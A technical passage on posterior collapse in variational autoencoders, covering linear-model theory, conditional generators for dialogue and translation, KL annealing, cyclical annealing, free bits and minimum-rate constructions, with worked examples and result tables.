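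This cause is therefore fairly easy to check in a model with Gaussian outputs. One can compare the variances of the data along their principal directions with the decoder's noise variance. If lowering the noise brings back collapsed dimensions, the noise was at least part of the problem. A text decoder that outputs word probabilities has no noise setting, so the check does not apply to it directly.

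### Deep networks that reconstruct badly

Dai and colleagues describe one way learned noise can end up too high. They trained plain autoencoders, which have no KL term, on small pictures of clothing, with between 1 and 10 hidden layers. The reconstruction error on the training data first fell with depth and then rose. A deeper network could have matched a shallower one, so the rise must mean that training got stuck. Convolutional networks and networks with skip connections showed the same pattern on other image datasets.

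In a VAE with the same layers, the best value for the learned noise variance equals the average squared reconstruction error. A network that reconstructs badly therefore learns a high noise variance, which makes dimensions collapse. Dai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the decoder, there is a finite noise level above which full collapse gives a lower loss. In their experiments with photographs of faces, deeper VAEs had larger reconstruction errors and more encoder standard deviations near 1, the prior's value.

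They also show that a slight nonlinearity in the decoder can create a bad local optimum, whereas a linear VAE with learned noise has none. Suppose the decoder sets any output within some cut-off of zero to exactly zero. However small the cut-off, there are datasets for which one solution reconstructs everything perfectly and another, fully collapsed solution is a local optimum. The proof needs only two data points.

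Training the same encoder and decoder as a plain autoencoder, without the KL term, can reveal this cause. If this autoencoder also reconstructs its training data poorly, and a shallower version does better, changing the KL term is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Equally good models with and without a code

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* attributes collapse to the model and the data. It proves that the true posterior collapses exactly when every code gives the data the same probability, even in models without neural networks or an approximate encoder. One of its examples has 5,000 data points in two well-separated clusters, a code with two possible values, and a very flexible decoder. In one of the best-fitting models, each value of the code stands for one cluster. In another, which has the same likelihood, the decoder produces the same mixture of both clusters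 for either value, so the code carries no information about the data.

The paper concludes that neither approximate inference nor faulty optimisation is the main source of collapse. The example supports only part of that conclusion, by showing that the likelihood cannot rule out an empty code, as in the first row of the ten-token table. A model with a useful code fits equally well, so something else must determine which of the two training finds, and that could be a lagging encoder. The theorem also covers only the true posterior, so, as the paper says, it does not apply when the decoder depends on the code but the encoder outputs only noise.

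The remedy that follows is a decoder in which different codes always produce different distributions, which makes exact collapse impossible. On Yahoo texts, such a model had a KL term of 7.2 nats, against 0.0 for a standard VAE, with almost the same log-likelihood (−519.5 and −519.7). Kinoshita and colleagues object that in practice the posterior is usually only nearly equal to the prior, which the guarantee does not rule out. Two codes can produce distributions that differ too little to matter. A sizeable gap in the shuffled-code test is therefore stronger evidence that a decoder uses its code than a proof that the codes are distinguishable is.

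### Does the KL term cause collapse?

Many early papers attributed collapse to the KL term, because it is smallest when the encoder outputs the prior. Lucas and colleagues dispute this. They prove that a linear VAE's ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact log-likelihood, which contains no separate KL term. In their linear model, maximising the likelihood directly would cause the same collapse.

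Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, reach the opposite verdict for a more general linear model. They split the KL term into a part that pulls the encoder's means towards zero and a part that pulls its variances towards the prior's. Even with the variances fixed at the prior's value, so that the second part has no effect, dimensions still collapse. Wang and Ziyin therefore put the blame on the pull on the means. For a VAE whose KL term has weight $\beta$, a dimension collapses when

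$$\lambda \le \beta\sigma^2.$$

Doubling the KL weight in the three-direction example thus removes the same dimension as doubling the noise does. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) also finds a threshold in $\beta$, by tracking a linear VAE during training.

When $\beta = 1$, the two sides agree on when a dimension collapses, and they disagree mostly because they compare the ELBO with different objectives. The collapse remains when Lucas and colleagues replace the ELBO with the exact likelihood, but it goes away when Wang and Ziyin reduce the weight of the KL term. Both results are correct. The exact likelihood averages over all codes that the prior allows, so it already penalizes making codes depend on the input, and the KL term makes that penalty explicit.

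They disagree more about learned noise. Lucas and colleagues regard it as necessary for a full code, while Wang and Ziyin say that it neither causes nor reliably prevents collapse. A simple case supports Wang and Ziyin's view. If the data had variance 1 in all three directions and the code had two dimensions, the learned noise variance would be 1 and both dimensions would collapse. Little would be lost in that case, since no direction varies more than the others. But the deep models, with 27 to 74 percent of their dimensions collapsed, also show that learning the noise does not always prevent collapse.

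Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, narrow down the cases in which full collapse can be the best solution. A decoder with Gaussian outputs that ignores its code can produce only a single Gaussian. On data with any other distribution, full collapse therefore cannot be the global optimum, provided the network is flexible enough and the noise is low enough for the model to fit the data. When such a model collapses completely on photographs, the likely reasons are too much noise or failed training. The argument does not rule out full collapse for an autoregressive decoder, which can fit data with any distribution without using a code.

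The effect of lowering the KL weight also depends on the cause. In the ten-token example, a weight of 0.5 reduces the KL penalty for using the code to half a bit, while the code still lowers the reconstruction loss by one bit, so the decoder that sees earlier tokens does better with the code. The tie returns when the weight goes back to 1. In a linear VAE with fixed noise, halving the weight moves the threshold as much as halving the noise. Dai and colleagues note that in a deep network stuck at full collapse, the gradients of both the KL and reconstruction terms are zero, so changing the weight has no effect.

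## Conditional generators that already have another input

A translation system works from a source sentence, a chatbot from the conversation so far, and a language model from a prompt. If such a generator also receives a code, the code can help predict only what that input and the earlier tokens leave uncertain, so it helps less when the input already predicts the output well.

### The conditional ELBO

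Let $c$ be the extra input, or condition, and let $x$ still be the data to reconstruct. In a conditional VAE the encoder reads both, the decoder receives the condition and the code, and the prior may depend on the condition. Training maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x|c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}\big[\log p(x|c,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|c)\big).$$

The relevant quantity is now $I(x;z|c)$, the information the code $z$ adds about $x$ beyond what $c$ provides. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about $x$ that remains given $c$.

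In the example of ten-token texts that are all As or all Bs, the code saved 9 bits for the decoder that predicts each token alone. The saving is smaller if a prompt gives the right letter 90 percent of the time and the prior depends on that prompt. Without the code, each token then takes 0.47 bits, for a total of 4.7 bits. With the code, the KL term is 0.47 bits and the tokens take none, so the code saves only 4.2 bits. If the prompt is always right, the code saves nothing, even though this decoder doesn't condition on earlier tokens. Weakening the decoder therefore helps less when the conditioning input is informative.

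### Correlation in linear conditional VAEs

In a linear VAE, a dimension collapses when the data's variance $\lambda$ in the matching direction is at most $\beta\sigma^2$, the KL weight times the decoder's noise variance. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, derive the conditional counterpart. Their encoder is linear in $x$ and $c$, their decoder is linear in $z$ and $c$, and their prior is the same Gaussian for every condition. The best solution works as follows:

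1. The decoder computes the best linear prediction of $x$ from $c$, without using the code.
2. The encoder subtracts that prediction from $x$ and encodes only the remainder.
3. If the remainder has variance $\theta$ in one of its principal directions, the matching dimension collapses when $\theta \le \beta\sigma^2$.

For a direction with variance $\lambda$ and correlation $\rho$ with the condition, the remainder has variance

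$$\theta = \lambda(1-\rho^2).$$

In the earlier three-direction example, the first direction had a variance of 4 and, with a noise variance of 1, a KL term of 0.69 nats. A condition with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the remainder's variance to 1.44 and the KL term to 0.18 nats. At a correlation of 0.9, the remainder's variance is 0.76 and the dimension collapses. Every dimension collapses if the condition equals the output, and collapse is least severe when the two are independent.

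Dang and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits, with the bottom left quarter of each image as the condition and the other three quarters as the output. They trained separate models on the digits 1, 9 and 7. The 16 largest values of $\theta$ sum to 6.41 for the 1s, 13.42 for the 9s and 18.64 for the 7s. The models, including the nonlinear models, collapsed most on the 1s and least on the 7s. This supports the threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because $\theta$ is also small when the output varies little, which may be true of the 1s.

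One of the remedies Dang and colleagues suggest is making the condition and output less correlated. That would defeat the purpose in translation, where the source sentence is useful because it predicts the translation.

### Dialogue and the bag-of-words loss

A code can add more information in dialogue, because one message can have many reasonable replies. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017) trained a conditional VAE on Switchboard, a set of 2,400 transcribed telephone conversations. The condition was the recent dialogue, the topic and a marker for whether the same person was still speaking. A 200-dimensional code was meant to capture what kind of reply came next.

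The decoder was a recurrent network that predicted the reply word by word, and it tended to ignore the code. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second prediction task, the bag-of-words loss. A small network reads the code and the condition and outputs a single score $f_v$ for each word $v$ in the vocabulary. Those scores have to account for every word of the reply, regardless of order:

$$\log p(x_{\text{bow}}|z,c) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{e^{f_{x_t}}}{\sum_{v} e^{f_v}}.$$

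Training adds this quantity to the ELBO. Since the small network never sees the earlier words, it can't use them in place of the code. For the ten-token texts without a prompt, the extra task takes 10 bits with an empty code and none with a code that names the letter. The total for the decoder that sees earlier tokens is then 11 bits with the empty code and 1 bit with the code that names the letter, where previously the two were tied. The second code's advantage comes entirely from predicting the same words a second time, since the main decoder gains no more from the code than before.

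Zhao and colleagues trained VAEs with no condition on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, to isolate the effect of the loss. They also tried KL annealing, which raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 during training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

| Training | Reconstruction perplexity | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122.0 | 0.05 |
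| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.72 | 7.41 |
| Both | 73.04 | 15.94 |

With annealing alone, the model went back to ignoring the code after the KL weight reached 1, so the result in the table depended on stopping early, but the code stayed in use when the bag-of-words loss was added. The perplexities make the improvement look larger than it is because they leave out the KL term. The fall from 122.0 to 73.04 lowers the loss by 0.51 nats per word, which outweighs the extra 15.9 nats in the KL term only in sentences longer than about 31 words.

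The replies themselves give better evidence that the code mattered. For the dialogue VAEs, Zhao and colleagues drew several codes from the prior and always took the most probable next word, so all variety came from the code. The comparison model had no code and sampled its words at random. They compared both models' replies with several acceptable ones, partly by dialogue act, which is what a reply does, such as making a statement or showing that one is listening. On a scale from 0 to 1, the VAE scored 0.604 for covering the acts in the acceptable replies, against 0.514 for the model without a code. Its individual replies matched an acceptable act slightly less well, at 0.704 against 0.736. The code thus produced a wider range of replies, some of them less suitable. A variant that also predicted the dialogue act from the code and the condition raised the match to 0.721, with coverage at 0.598.

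### Translation, where the source says nearly everything

A source sentence restricts its translation much more than a conversation restricts the next reply. In *Addressing Posterior Collapse with Mutual Information for Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation* (2020), McCarthy, Li and colleagues also used a stronger decoder, a Transformer that can attend to any part of the source at every step. They did not want to weaken it, because translation needs a strong decoder.

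They changed the objective in two ways. The first was to add the mutual information between the code and the sentence pair to the ELBO. This cancels the corresponding part of the KL term and leaves only the mismatch with the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}\big[\log p(x|c,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The second was a bag-of-words decoder that saw only the code. Its predictions made up 10 percent of the final word probabilities, and the main decoder's made up the rest.

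On Romanian–English, a model with the standard objective and KL annealing had a KL term of 0.001, and its code contained almost no information about the translation. With both changes, the KL term was 0.17 and the estimated mutual information between the code and the translation was 0.31, less than half a bit per sentence. The loss per token barely moved, from 3.17 to 3.16. Some of the information in the code may repeat the source, since the estimate does not subtract what the source already reveals. Training with a bag-of-words decoder that cannot see the source encourages this repetition. The dialogue model's bag-of-words network had the condition as an input, so training encouraged it less.

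Translation quality tells a similar story. The table gives BLEU scores against a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Romanian–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 34.73 | 30.89 |
| Code, standard objective | 34.16 | 29.76 |
| Code, bag-of-words decoder only | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Code, both changes | 34.76 | 31.39 |

Together, the two changes gained 0.03 points over a model with no code on one language pair and 0.5 on the other. With the standard objective, the code collapsed and the model did worse on both pairs than the model with no code.

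The gains were larger with poor training data. McCarthy and colleagues added up to 5 million noisy sentence pairs from the web to a Sinhala–English training set. As the added pairs increased from 1 million to 5 million, the plain Transformer's score fell from 7.64 to 5.12, while their model's rose from 8.79 to 9.81. The code could plausibly help by accounting for content in mismatched sentences that the source does not explain. But the extra training task may also have made the model more robust, and the experiment did not test a version with a collapsed code or with the bag-of-words decoder alone. Shuffling the trained model's codes would help separate the two explanations.

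### Pretrained language models as generators

A pretrained language model can ignore the code even more easily than the dialogue and translation decoders could, because it can already predict its data, while they had to learn to during training. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) study an extreme case in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. A language model can often solve a problem in several ways, for example by adding a list of numbers from left to right or in pairs. They want a code that selects the method without changing the overall distribution of the model's responses.

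Their system has three parts, each adapted from the same pretrained model with small updates. A router reads the prompt and outputs a distribution over codes, which serves as the prior. A generator writes the response from the prompt and the code, which enters as one extra token. An encoder, used only in training, infers the code from the prompt and response. The training responses are samples from the original model, so a generator that behaves like the original model and ignores the code fits them perfectly from the start.

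Altabaa and Lafferty show why the ELBO provides no reason to leave that solution. If the generator and router fit the encoder's codes perfectly, the expected loss with KL weight $\beta$ is

$$H(x|c) - (1-\beta)\,I(x;z|c),$$

where $H(x|c)$ is the uncertainty about the response given the prompt. At $\beta = 1$ the information term disappears, so an informative code and an empty one tie, as in the ten-token example. Below 1 the objective rewards information, but it rewards any information about the response. A code for length or formatting could do better than one for the method.

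The proposed remedy uses the original model as a yardstick. Let $b_t$ be the original model's loss on token $t$, its surprisal, and $\bar b$ its average loss per token. The new reconstruction term is

$$\frac{1}{\bar b}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}\Big[\sum_t a_t\big(-\log p(x_t|c,z,x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

with weights $a_t$ that are larger where $b_t$ is larger. Dividing by $\bar b$ makes the term equal 1 on average for a generator that ignores the code, so it measures the fraction of the original loss that remains. The weights matter because a choice of method may show up in only a few tokens. Take a response with one token at which the model chooses among three methods, with a surprisal of 1.1 nats, and 40 tokens with 0.05 nats each. With equal weights, the choice accounts for 35 percent of the original loss. With weights proportional to surprisal, it accounts for 92 percent.

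Altabaa and Lafferty built six kinds of algorithmic task, including sorting, addition and linear equations, each with three solution methods. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of the methods, then trained the code without method labels. They measured fidelity, the share of responses that are valid solutions, and alignment, how often a code drawn for one problem leads to the same method when reused on another problem of the same kind. With three equally common methods, a code that the generator ignores would score about one third on alignment by chance.

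Standard ELBO training kept fidelity high, but the KL term collapsed and alignment stayed low. The new objective also kept fidelity high, and its codes transferred the method from one problem to another. In separate runs with randomly initialised models, the new objective worked once the KL weight was small enough. The ELBO versions remained weak at all three weights tried (1, 0.1 and 0.01), so lowering the weight was not enough on its own. Giving more weight to tokens with low surprisal reduced alignment, which supports the explanation that information about the choice of method is in the uncertain tokens.

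However, the model had not learned one general set of strategies, since the same region of the code space could stand for different methods in different kinds of task. The tasks are also synthetic, with methods that a program can recognise. In open-ended text, the code may instead capture other uncertain choices, such as wording.

### Ignoring the code and ignoring the condition

A conditional generator can ignore either of its inputs, and the two failures need different remedies. The shuffled-code test can distinguish them if we replace only one input at a time.

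| Wrong condition, right code | Right condition, wrong code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises | No change | Ignores the code |
| No change | Loss rises | Ignores the condition |
| No change | No change | Ignores both and relies on earlier tokens |
| Loss rises | Loss rises | Uses both |

The wrong code should come from another output for the same condition. A code from an unrelated example may conflict with the condition, which can raise the loss even if the right code only repeats what the condition already provides.

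A chatbot that keeps replying "I don't know" may be using the conversation correctly but picking the safest of many possible replies, because it has no code to select a more specific one. People easily mistake this for ignoring the conversation, since the reply fits almost any conversation. Altabaa and Lafferty's ELBO models are a clearer case. They solved the problem in the prompt, so they used the condition, but their codes did not control the method.

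A decoder often ignores the condition for the opposite reason, that the code contains too much. During training the encoder sees the output, and with no limit on the rate it could put the whole output into the code. The decoder would then learn to copy from the code instead of using the condition. When the trained model draws its code from the prior, its output may have little to do with the condition. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) uses a KL term to prevent this kind of shortcut in a model that predicts image features. Lowering the KL weight to get the decoder to use the code can therefore make it more likely to ignore the condition. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is also a conditional generator, and it may likewise produce fluent text that ignores the activation.

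## Changing the KL term: annealing, free bits and fixed minimum rates

Under the ELBO, a useful code and an empty one can tie, and a lower weight on the KL term breaks the tie in favour of the useful code. Many remedies for collapse therefore keep the encoder and decoder as they are and change only the part of the loss that contains the KL term. Write the training loss as

$$L = D + \beta R,$$

where $D$ is the reconstruction loss, $R$ is the KL term and $\beta$ is its weight. With $\beta = 1$ this is the negative ELBO.

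### KL annealing

Bowman and colleagues proposed KL annealing, in which $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the encoder can put information into the code without a KL penalty, and the decoder can learn what the codes mean. By the end the loss is the true negative ELBO, so the finished model is an ordinary VAE.

The main setting is how fast the weight rises. Bowman and colleagues used an S-shaped schedule and tuned its speed by trial. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, raised the weight linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data).

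The KL term follows a typical curve during annealing. In Bowman and colleagues' runs on the Penn Treebank, it rose sharply early on, dropped sharply once the weight took effect, and then rose slowly until training converged. The early spike occurs partly because the encoder can shrink its standard deviations almost to zero without penalty while the KL term has no weight. A dimension with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 4.6 nats. Widening the standard deviation to 0.5 cuts that to 0.82 nats without moving the mean. A sharp drop therefore doesn't indicate failure by itself, but a KL term that keeps falling to zero and stays there does.

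The annealed VAE reached a test loss of 101 nats per sentence (99 for reconstruction and 2 for the KL term), compared with 100 for a plain language model. The VAE's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Bowman and colleagues considered only settings that gave a non-trivial KL term, and they took each model at its best step on development data. Their result therefore shows that a text VAE can keep 2 nats in its code, but not how often annealing achieves this. They also used word dropout, which hides some of the earlier words from the decoder. Without annealing and word dropout, the KL term reliably ended at zero.

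### Why the code often disappears at full weight

Annealing changes the path training takes but not the loss function it ends with. Suppose that using a code adds 3 nats to the KL term but lowers the reconstruction loss by only 2.8 nats, because the encoder doesn't exactly match the true posterior. The code lowers the total loss as long as $\beta$ is below $2.8/3$, or about 0.93. It therefore lasts for most of the schedule, but near the end it raises the total loss and training starts to remove it.

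If the code instead lowered the reconstruction loss by 3.2 nats, it would still be worth keeping at $\beta = 1$. Annealing can lead training to such a code, which a run that starts at full weight might never find, but it cannot help if no such code exists.

In practice, the decoder often ends up ignoring the code even with annealing. Zhao and colleagues had to stop training their annealed Penn Treebank model early to keep its KL term at 2 nats. When Li and colleagues trained with annealing to the end on the same corpus, the KL term was 0.00 and the perplexity was 101.40, compared with 101.39 without annealing. The KL term was also 0.00 with annealing on Yahoo texts. Annealing did better on SNLI, which contains descriptions of everyday scenes about 11 tokens long, where it raised the KL term from 0.04 to 1.42 nats.

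Annealing is still useful in combination with other remedies. Long and colleagues took three kinds of text VAE that already had another protection against collapse, such as aggressive encoder training, and trained each with and without annealing. Annealing improved the likelihood of all three on both Yahoo and Yelp, by between 0.8 and 1.6 nats per text. Their standard VAE, whose only protection was annealing, ended up with an empty code and matched a plain language model.

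### Cyclical annealing

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, repeat the increase several times. They divide $T$ training steps into $M$ cycles, and in each cycle the weight rises from 0 to 1 over a fraction $a$ of the steps and then stays at 1:

$$\beta_t = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau_t}{a}\Big), \qquad \tau_t = \frac{(t-1) \bmod \lceil T/M \rceil}{T/M}.$$

The default settings are $M = 4$ and $a = 0.5$. With 40,000 steps, each cycle lasts 10,000 steps, and the weight rises for the first 5,000 and stays at its full value for the rest. A single cycle with a small $a$ is ordinary annealing.

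The reasoning is that early in training the codes are close to random, so the decoder learns to rely on the earlier words. Annealing delays the KL penalty until the codes are informative, but with little or no penalty the encoder's distributions shrink almost to points. After one full cycle, the encoder has learned proper distributions under the true ELBO. When the weight drops back to 0, the decoder can train again on better codes than it had at the start.

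Fu and colleagues compared the schedules on the Penn Treebank. The negative ELBO below includes the KL term at full weight, whatever its weight in training. All values are in nats.

| Schedule | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One increase, to 1 | 101.73 | 0.91 | 102.63 |
| Four cycles, to 1 | 100.51 | 1.96 | 102.46 |
| One increase, to 0.5 | 97.36 | 9.61 | 106.96 |
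| Four cycles, to 0.5 | 95.22 | 9.48 | 104.70 |

Repeating the cycle doubled the KL term and slightly improved the ELBO. Keeping the KL weight at 0.5 or below preserved far more information, but made the ELBO 2 to 4 nats worse, so a lower weight alone does not explain the schedule's improvement in the ELBO. The schedule also adds almost no computation.

The effect was larger on the Switchboard telephone conversations. For a conditional VAE without the bag-of-words loss, the cycles raised the KL term from 0.27 to 4.10 nats, and a measure of how well the replies covered the wording of acceptable ones rose from 0.122 to 0.220. In one example about choosing a college, all five replies from the model with ordinary annealing were versions of "i'm not sure". With cycles, the replies ranged from "oh really" to a remark about the biggest problem the speaker had seen. The model with the bag-of-words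 loss already used the code, and the cycles raised its KL term only from 14.06 to 15.55.

Other groups could not reliably reproduce the benefit of cyclical annealing. Long and colleagues found a KL term of 0.0 on Yahoo and 0.4 on Yelp. Li and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' default schedule in their own code and got a KL term of 2.83 nats on Yahoo, but the reconstruction loss was 333.8, worse than the 329.1 of a collapsed VAE. When they switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, the KL term was 0.03 on Yahoo and 0.00 on the Penn Treebank. The method's success seems to depend on the data and the optimiser.

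With cyclical annealing, it is best to record the KL term at the end of each full-weight stage, because a measurement in the middle of a cycle would miss a later collapse. If the KL term rises at the start of every cycle and returns to zero by the end, the cycles are repeating the same collapse.

### Free bits

Free bits keep the loss the same throughout training and leave a fixed amount of information unpenalised. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, proposed them because training on the plain ELBO often got stuck, and they wanted a remedy without a schedule. They divide the code into groups of dimensions and replace each group's KL term with the larger of that term and a floor $\lambda$:

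$$L = D + \sum_j \max\!\Big(\lambda,\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_j|x)\,\|\,p(z_j))\big]\Big),$$

where $z_j$ is a group and $B$ is the current batch of inputs. Because the floor applies to the batch average, one input can use more than $\lambda$ nats and another less. Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0 to 8 nats per group on CIFAR-10 images. Floors from 0.125 to 2 improved the result by more than 0.1 nats, so the exact value did not matter much within that range.

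A small example shows how the floor affects the gradients. Suppose a code has three dimensions, each with a floor of 0.5 nats. For simplicity, suppose also that there is a single input and that the standard deviations are fixed at 1. The KL term of each dimension is then $\mu^2/2$, so the penalty pulls the mean $\mu$ towards zero with a strength of $|\mu|$.

| Dimension | Mean | KL term | Pull, plain ELBO | Pull, free bits |
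|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The plain KL term is 2.4 nats, and the free-bits penalty is $0.5 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.0$ nats. The larger penalty does no harm because the first two dimensions contribute a constant, which has zero gradient.

Now suppose that increasing the mean in dimension 1 or 2 lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.3 nats per unit. Under the plain ELBO, the KL penalty is stronger than this gain, so both means shrink to 0.3, where the two gradients cancel and the KL is 0.045 nats in each dimension. With free bits, the KL term has no gradient below its floor of 0.5, so both means grow until they reach 1, where the KL equals the floor.

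Under free bits, the weight on the KL term's gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when the KL term rises above the threshold. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, criticise this discontinuity and compare two methods that avoid it. Both choose a target rate $r$ and adjust the KL weight $\beta$ during training to reach it. Soft free bits, which Chen and colleagues introduced, lowers $\beta$ by a fixed step when the KL term is clearly below the target and raises it when the KL term is clearly above. This requires a step size and two tolerances besides the target. Pelsmaeker and Aziz's own method, minimum desired rate, maximises the ELBO subject to the KL term exceeding $r$. The size of each change to $\beta$ then depends on how far the KL term is from the target, so the method doesn't need the extra settings.

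Unlike annealing, these methods don't have to finish at $\beta = 1$, so the weight can stay lower if the code would disappear at full weight. Pelsmaeker and Aziz systematically searched each technique's settings and concluded that many performed about equally well with enough resources. The jump in the gradient is therefore a minor flaw and not much of a reason to avoid free bits.

It matters more whether the floor applies to each dimension or to the whole KL term. In the example, a single floor of 1.5 nats on the total would have no effect at the values shown, because dimension 3 alone exceeds it. The full penalty would then apply to the first two dimensions and shrink their KL. A floor on the total therefore tends to concentrate information in a few dimensions, while separate floors keep all of them in use.

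Li and colleagues tested both versions on the Penn Treebank with 32-dimensional codes. They report the floor as a total, which the version with separate floors appears to divide among the dimensions. With a floor of 7 nats on the total, the code had 4 active units and a KL term of 7.05 nats. With separate floors, all 32 units were active and the KL term was 6.74 nats, but the reconstruction loss was higher, at 99.0 nats against 95.6. Spreading 7 nats over 32 dimensions leaves about 0.2 nats in each, which may be hard for a decoder to use.

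### A minimum rate built into the model

Free bits remove the penalty below the floor, but the KL term can still fall to zero if the code gives no help with reconstruction. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs*, rule this out by restricting the distributions themselves. They choose families for the encoder and the prior that can never coincide, so that

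$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the trainable parameters of the prior and the encoder. They call $\delta$ the committed rate. The loss is still the plain negative ELBO, with no schedule and no floor.

The simplest case they mention is a pair of Gaussians with fixed, unequal variances. Let the prior have a standard deviation of 1 and fix the encoder's at 0.5. A dimension's KL term is smallest when its mean is 0, and the smallest value is

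$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.25 - \log 0.25 - 1\big) \approx 0.32 \text{ nats}.$$

A code with 32 such dimensions has a KL term of at least 10.2 nats, whatever training does.

That minimum contains no information about the input. If the mean is 0 for every input, the decoder receives noise that is narrower than the prior, and the whole 0.32 nats comes from the mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior.

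The constraint helps because it reduces how much the KL term rises when a dimension carries information. Suppose the encoder's means vary across inputs like a Gaussian with variance 0.75. Together with the encoder's own variance of 0.25, this makes $q(z)$ match the prior exactly. The KL term is then 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information. An empty dimension already has a KL term of 0.32 nats under the constraint, so moving from it to this one adds 0.69 nats of information but only 0.37 nats to the KL term. A strong decoder that would be indifferent between the two under an ordinary ELBO now does better with the informative code.

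The corresponding failure is a KL term that stays at $\delta$ throughout training. The encoder's means are then not moving, and the model has a permanent penalty with no benefit.

Pelsmaeker and Aziz propose a related construction in which the prior has several peaks and the encoder's distribution for each input has only one. These distributions can never match, so the KL term cannot be exactly zero. To cover all the peaks on average, the encoder has to send different inputs to different peaks, which creates mutual information between inputs and codes. Pelsmaeker and Aziz concede that the encoder might sort inputs by some shallow feature, and that the decoder might ignore the code anyway.

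### Autoencoder pretraining with free bits

Free bits don't guarantee that the codes are informative when the decoder starts learning. Li and colleagues therefore combine them with a pretrained encoder:

1. Train the encoder and decoder without the KL term until they converge.
2. Keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a randomly initialised one. Keeping the old decoder gave worse perplexity in preliminary tests.
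3. Train both on the free-bits loss with a separate floor for each dimension, and raise the weight of the whole penalty from 0 to 1 over the first 10 epochs.

The third step needs the gradual increase because the pretrained encoder starts with a KL term far above the floor, where free bits give no protection. The table shows what each part contributes, with losses and KL terms in nats per text. The floor applies to the total KL of the code.

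| Data and training | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, standard VAE | 101.39 | 101.27 | 0.00 | 101.27 |
| Pretraining only | 102.26 | 101.46 | 0.00 | 101.46 |
| Pretraining and annealing | 97.74 | 99.67 | 1.01 | 100.68 |
| All three, floor of 4 | 96.17 | 96.91 | 4.99 | 101.90 |
| All three, floor of 8 | 98.07 | 92.60 | 10.95 | 103.56 |
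| Yahoo, standard VAE | 61.52 | 329.10 | 0.00 | 329.10 |
| All three, floor of 6 | 59.23 | 317.39 | 12.09 | 329.48 |
| All three, floor of 9 | 59.60 | 315.09 | 15.49 | 330.58 |

With pretraining alone, the code collapsed as soon as joint training on the full ELBO began, so a good initial encoder is not enough. Adding annealing gave most of the perplexity improvement but left only 1 nat in the code. Adding the floor as well made the code much more informative, and perplexity was still lower than for a language model without a code, which had a perplexity of 100.47 on the Penn Treebank and 60.75 on Yahoo.

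The combined method has a worse ELBO than the collapsed VAE in every case shown, although it predicts the text better. This can happen because the ELBO equals $\log p(x)$ minus the mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior. Li and colleagues estimated $\log p(x)$ separately, using 1,000 codes per text. On the Penn Treebank, the model with a floor of 4 had an estimated loss of 100.08 nats, 1.82 below its negative ELBO. The collapsed VAE's estimated loss was 101.23 nats, only 0.04 below its negative ELBO, because an encoder can match the true posterior almost perfectly when the code is empty. Choosing between these two models by ELBO would therefore favor the collapsed VAE, even though its estimated loss is 1.15 nats higher.

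The codes were also more useful for classification. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones using only the codes. With 100 labelled reviews, it was right 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for a standard VAE and 78.4 percent for a plain autoencoder. None of the other methods did better than 83.8 percent even with 10,000 labels. But sentences were still hard to reconstruct from their codes. On SNLI, the reconstructions scored 8.6 BLEU out of 100, against 1.8 for the standard VAE and 60.8 for a plain autoencoder.

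### When a higher KL term does not help the decoder

A floor on the KL term constrains only the encoder's distribution. The encoder can satisfy it with a constant mean that conveys nothing, or with real information that the decoder fails to use. Comparing the increase in the KL term with the improvement in reconstruction shows roughly how much the decoder gets from the code. The values below are in nats, and the improvement is relative to Li and colleagues' collapsed VAE on the same data.

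| Data and type of floor | KL term | Improvement in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 7 on the total | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| Penn Treebank, 7 over separate dimensions | 6.74 | 2.30 |
| Penn Treebank, 6 over separate dimensions, pretrained | 8.15 | 6.75 |
| Yahoo, 2 on the total | 2.04 | −0.50 |
| Yahoo, 9 on the total | 9.08 | 6.19 |
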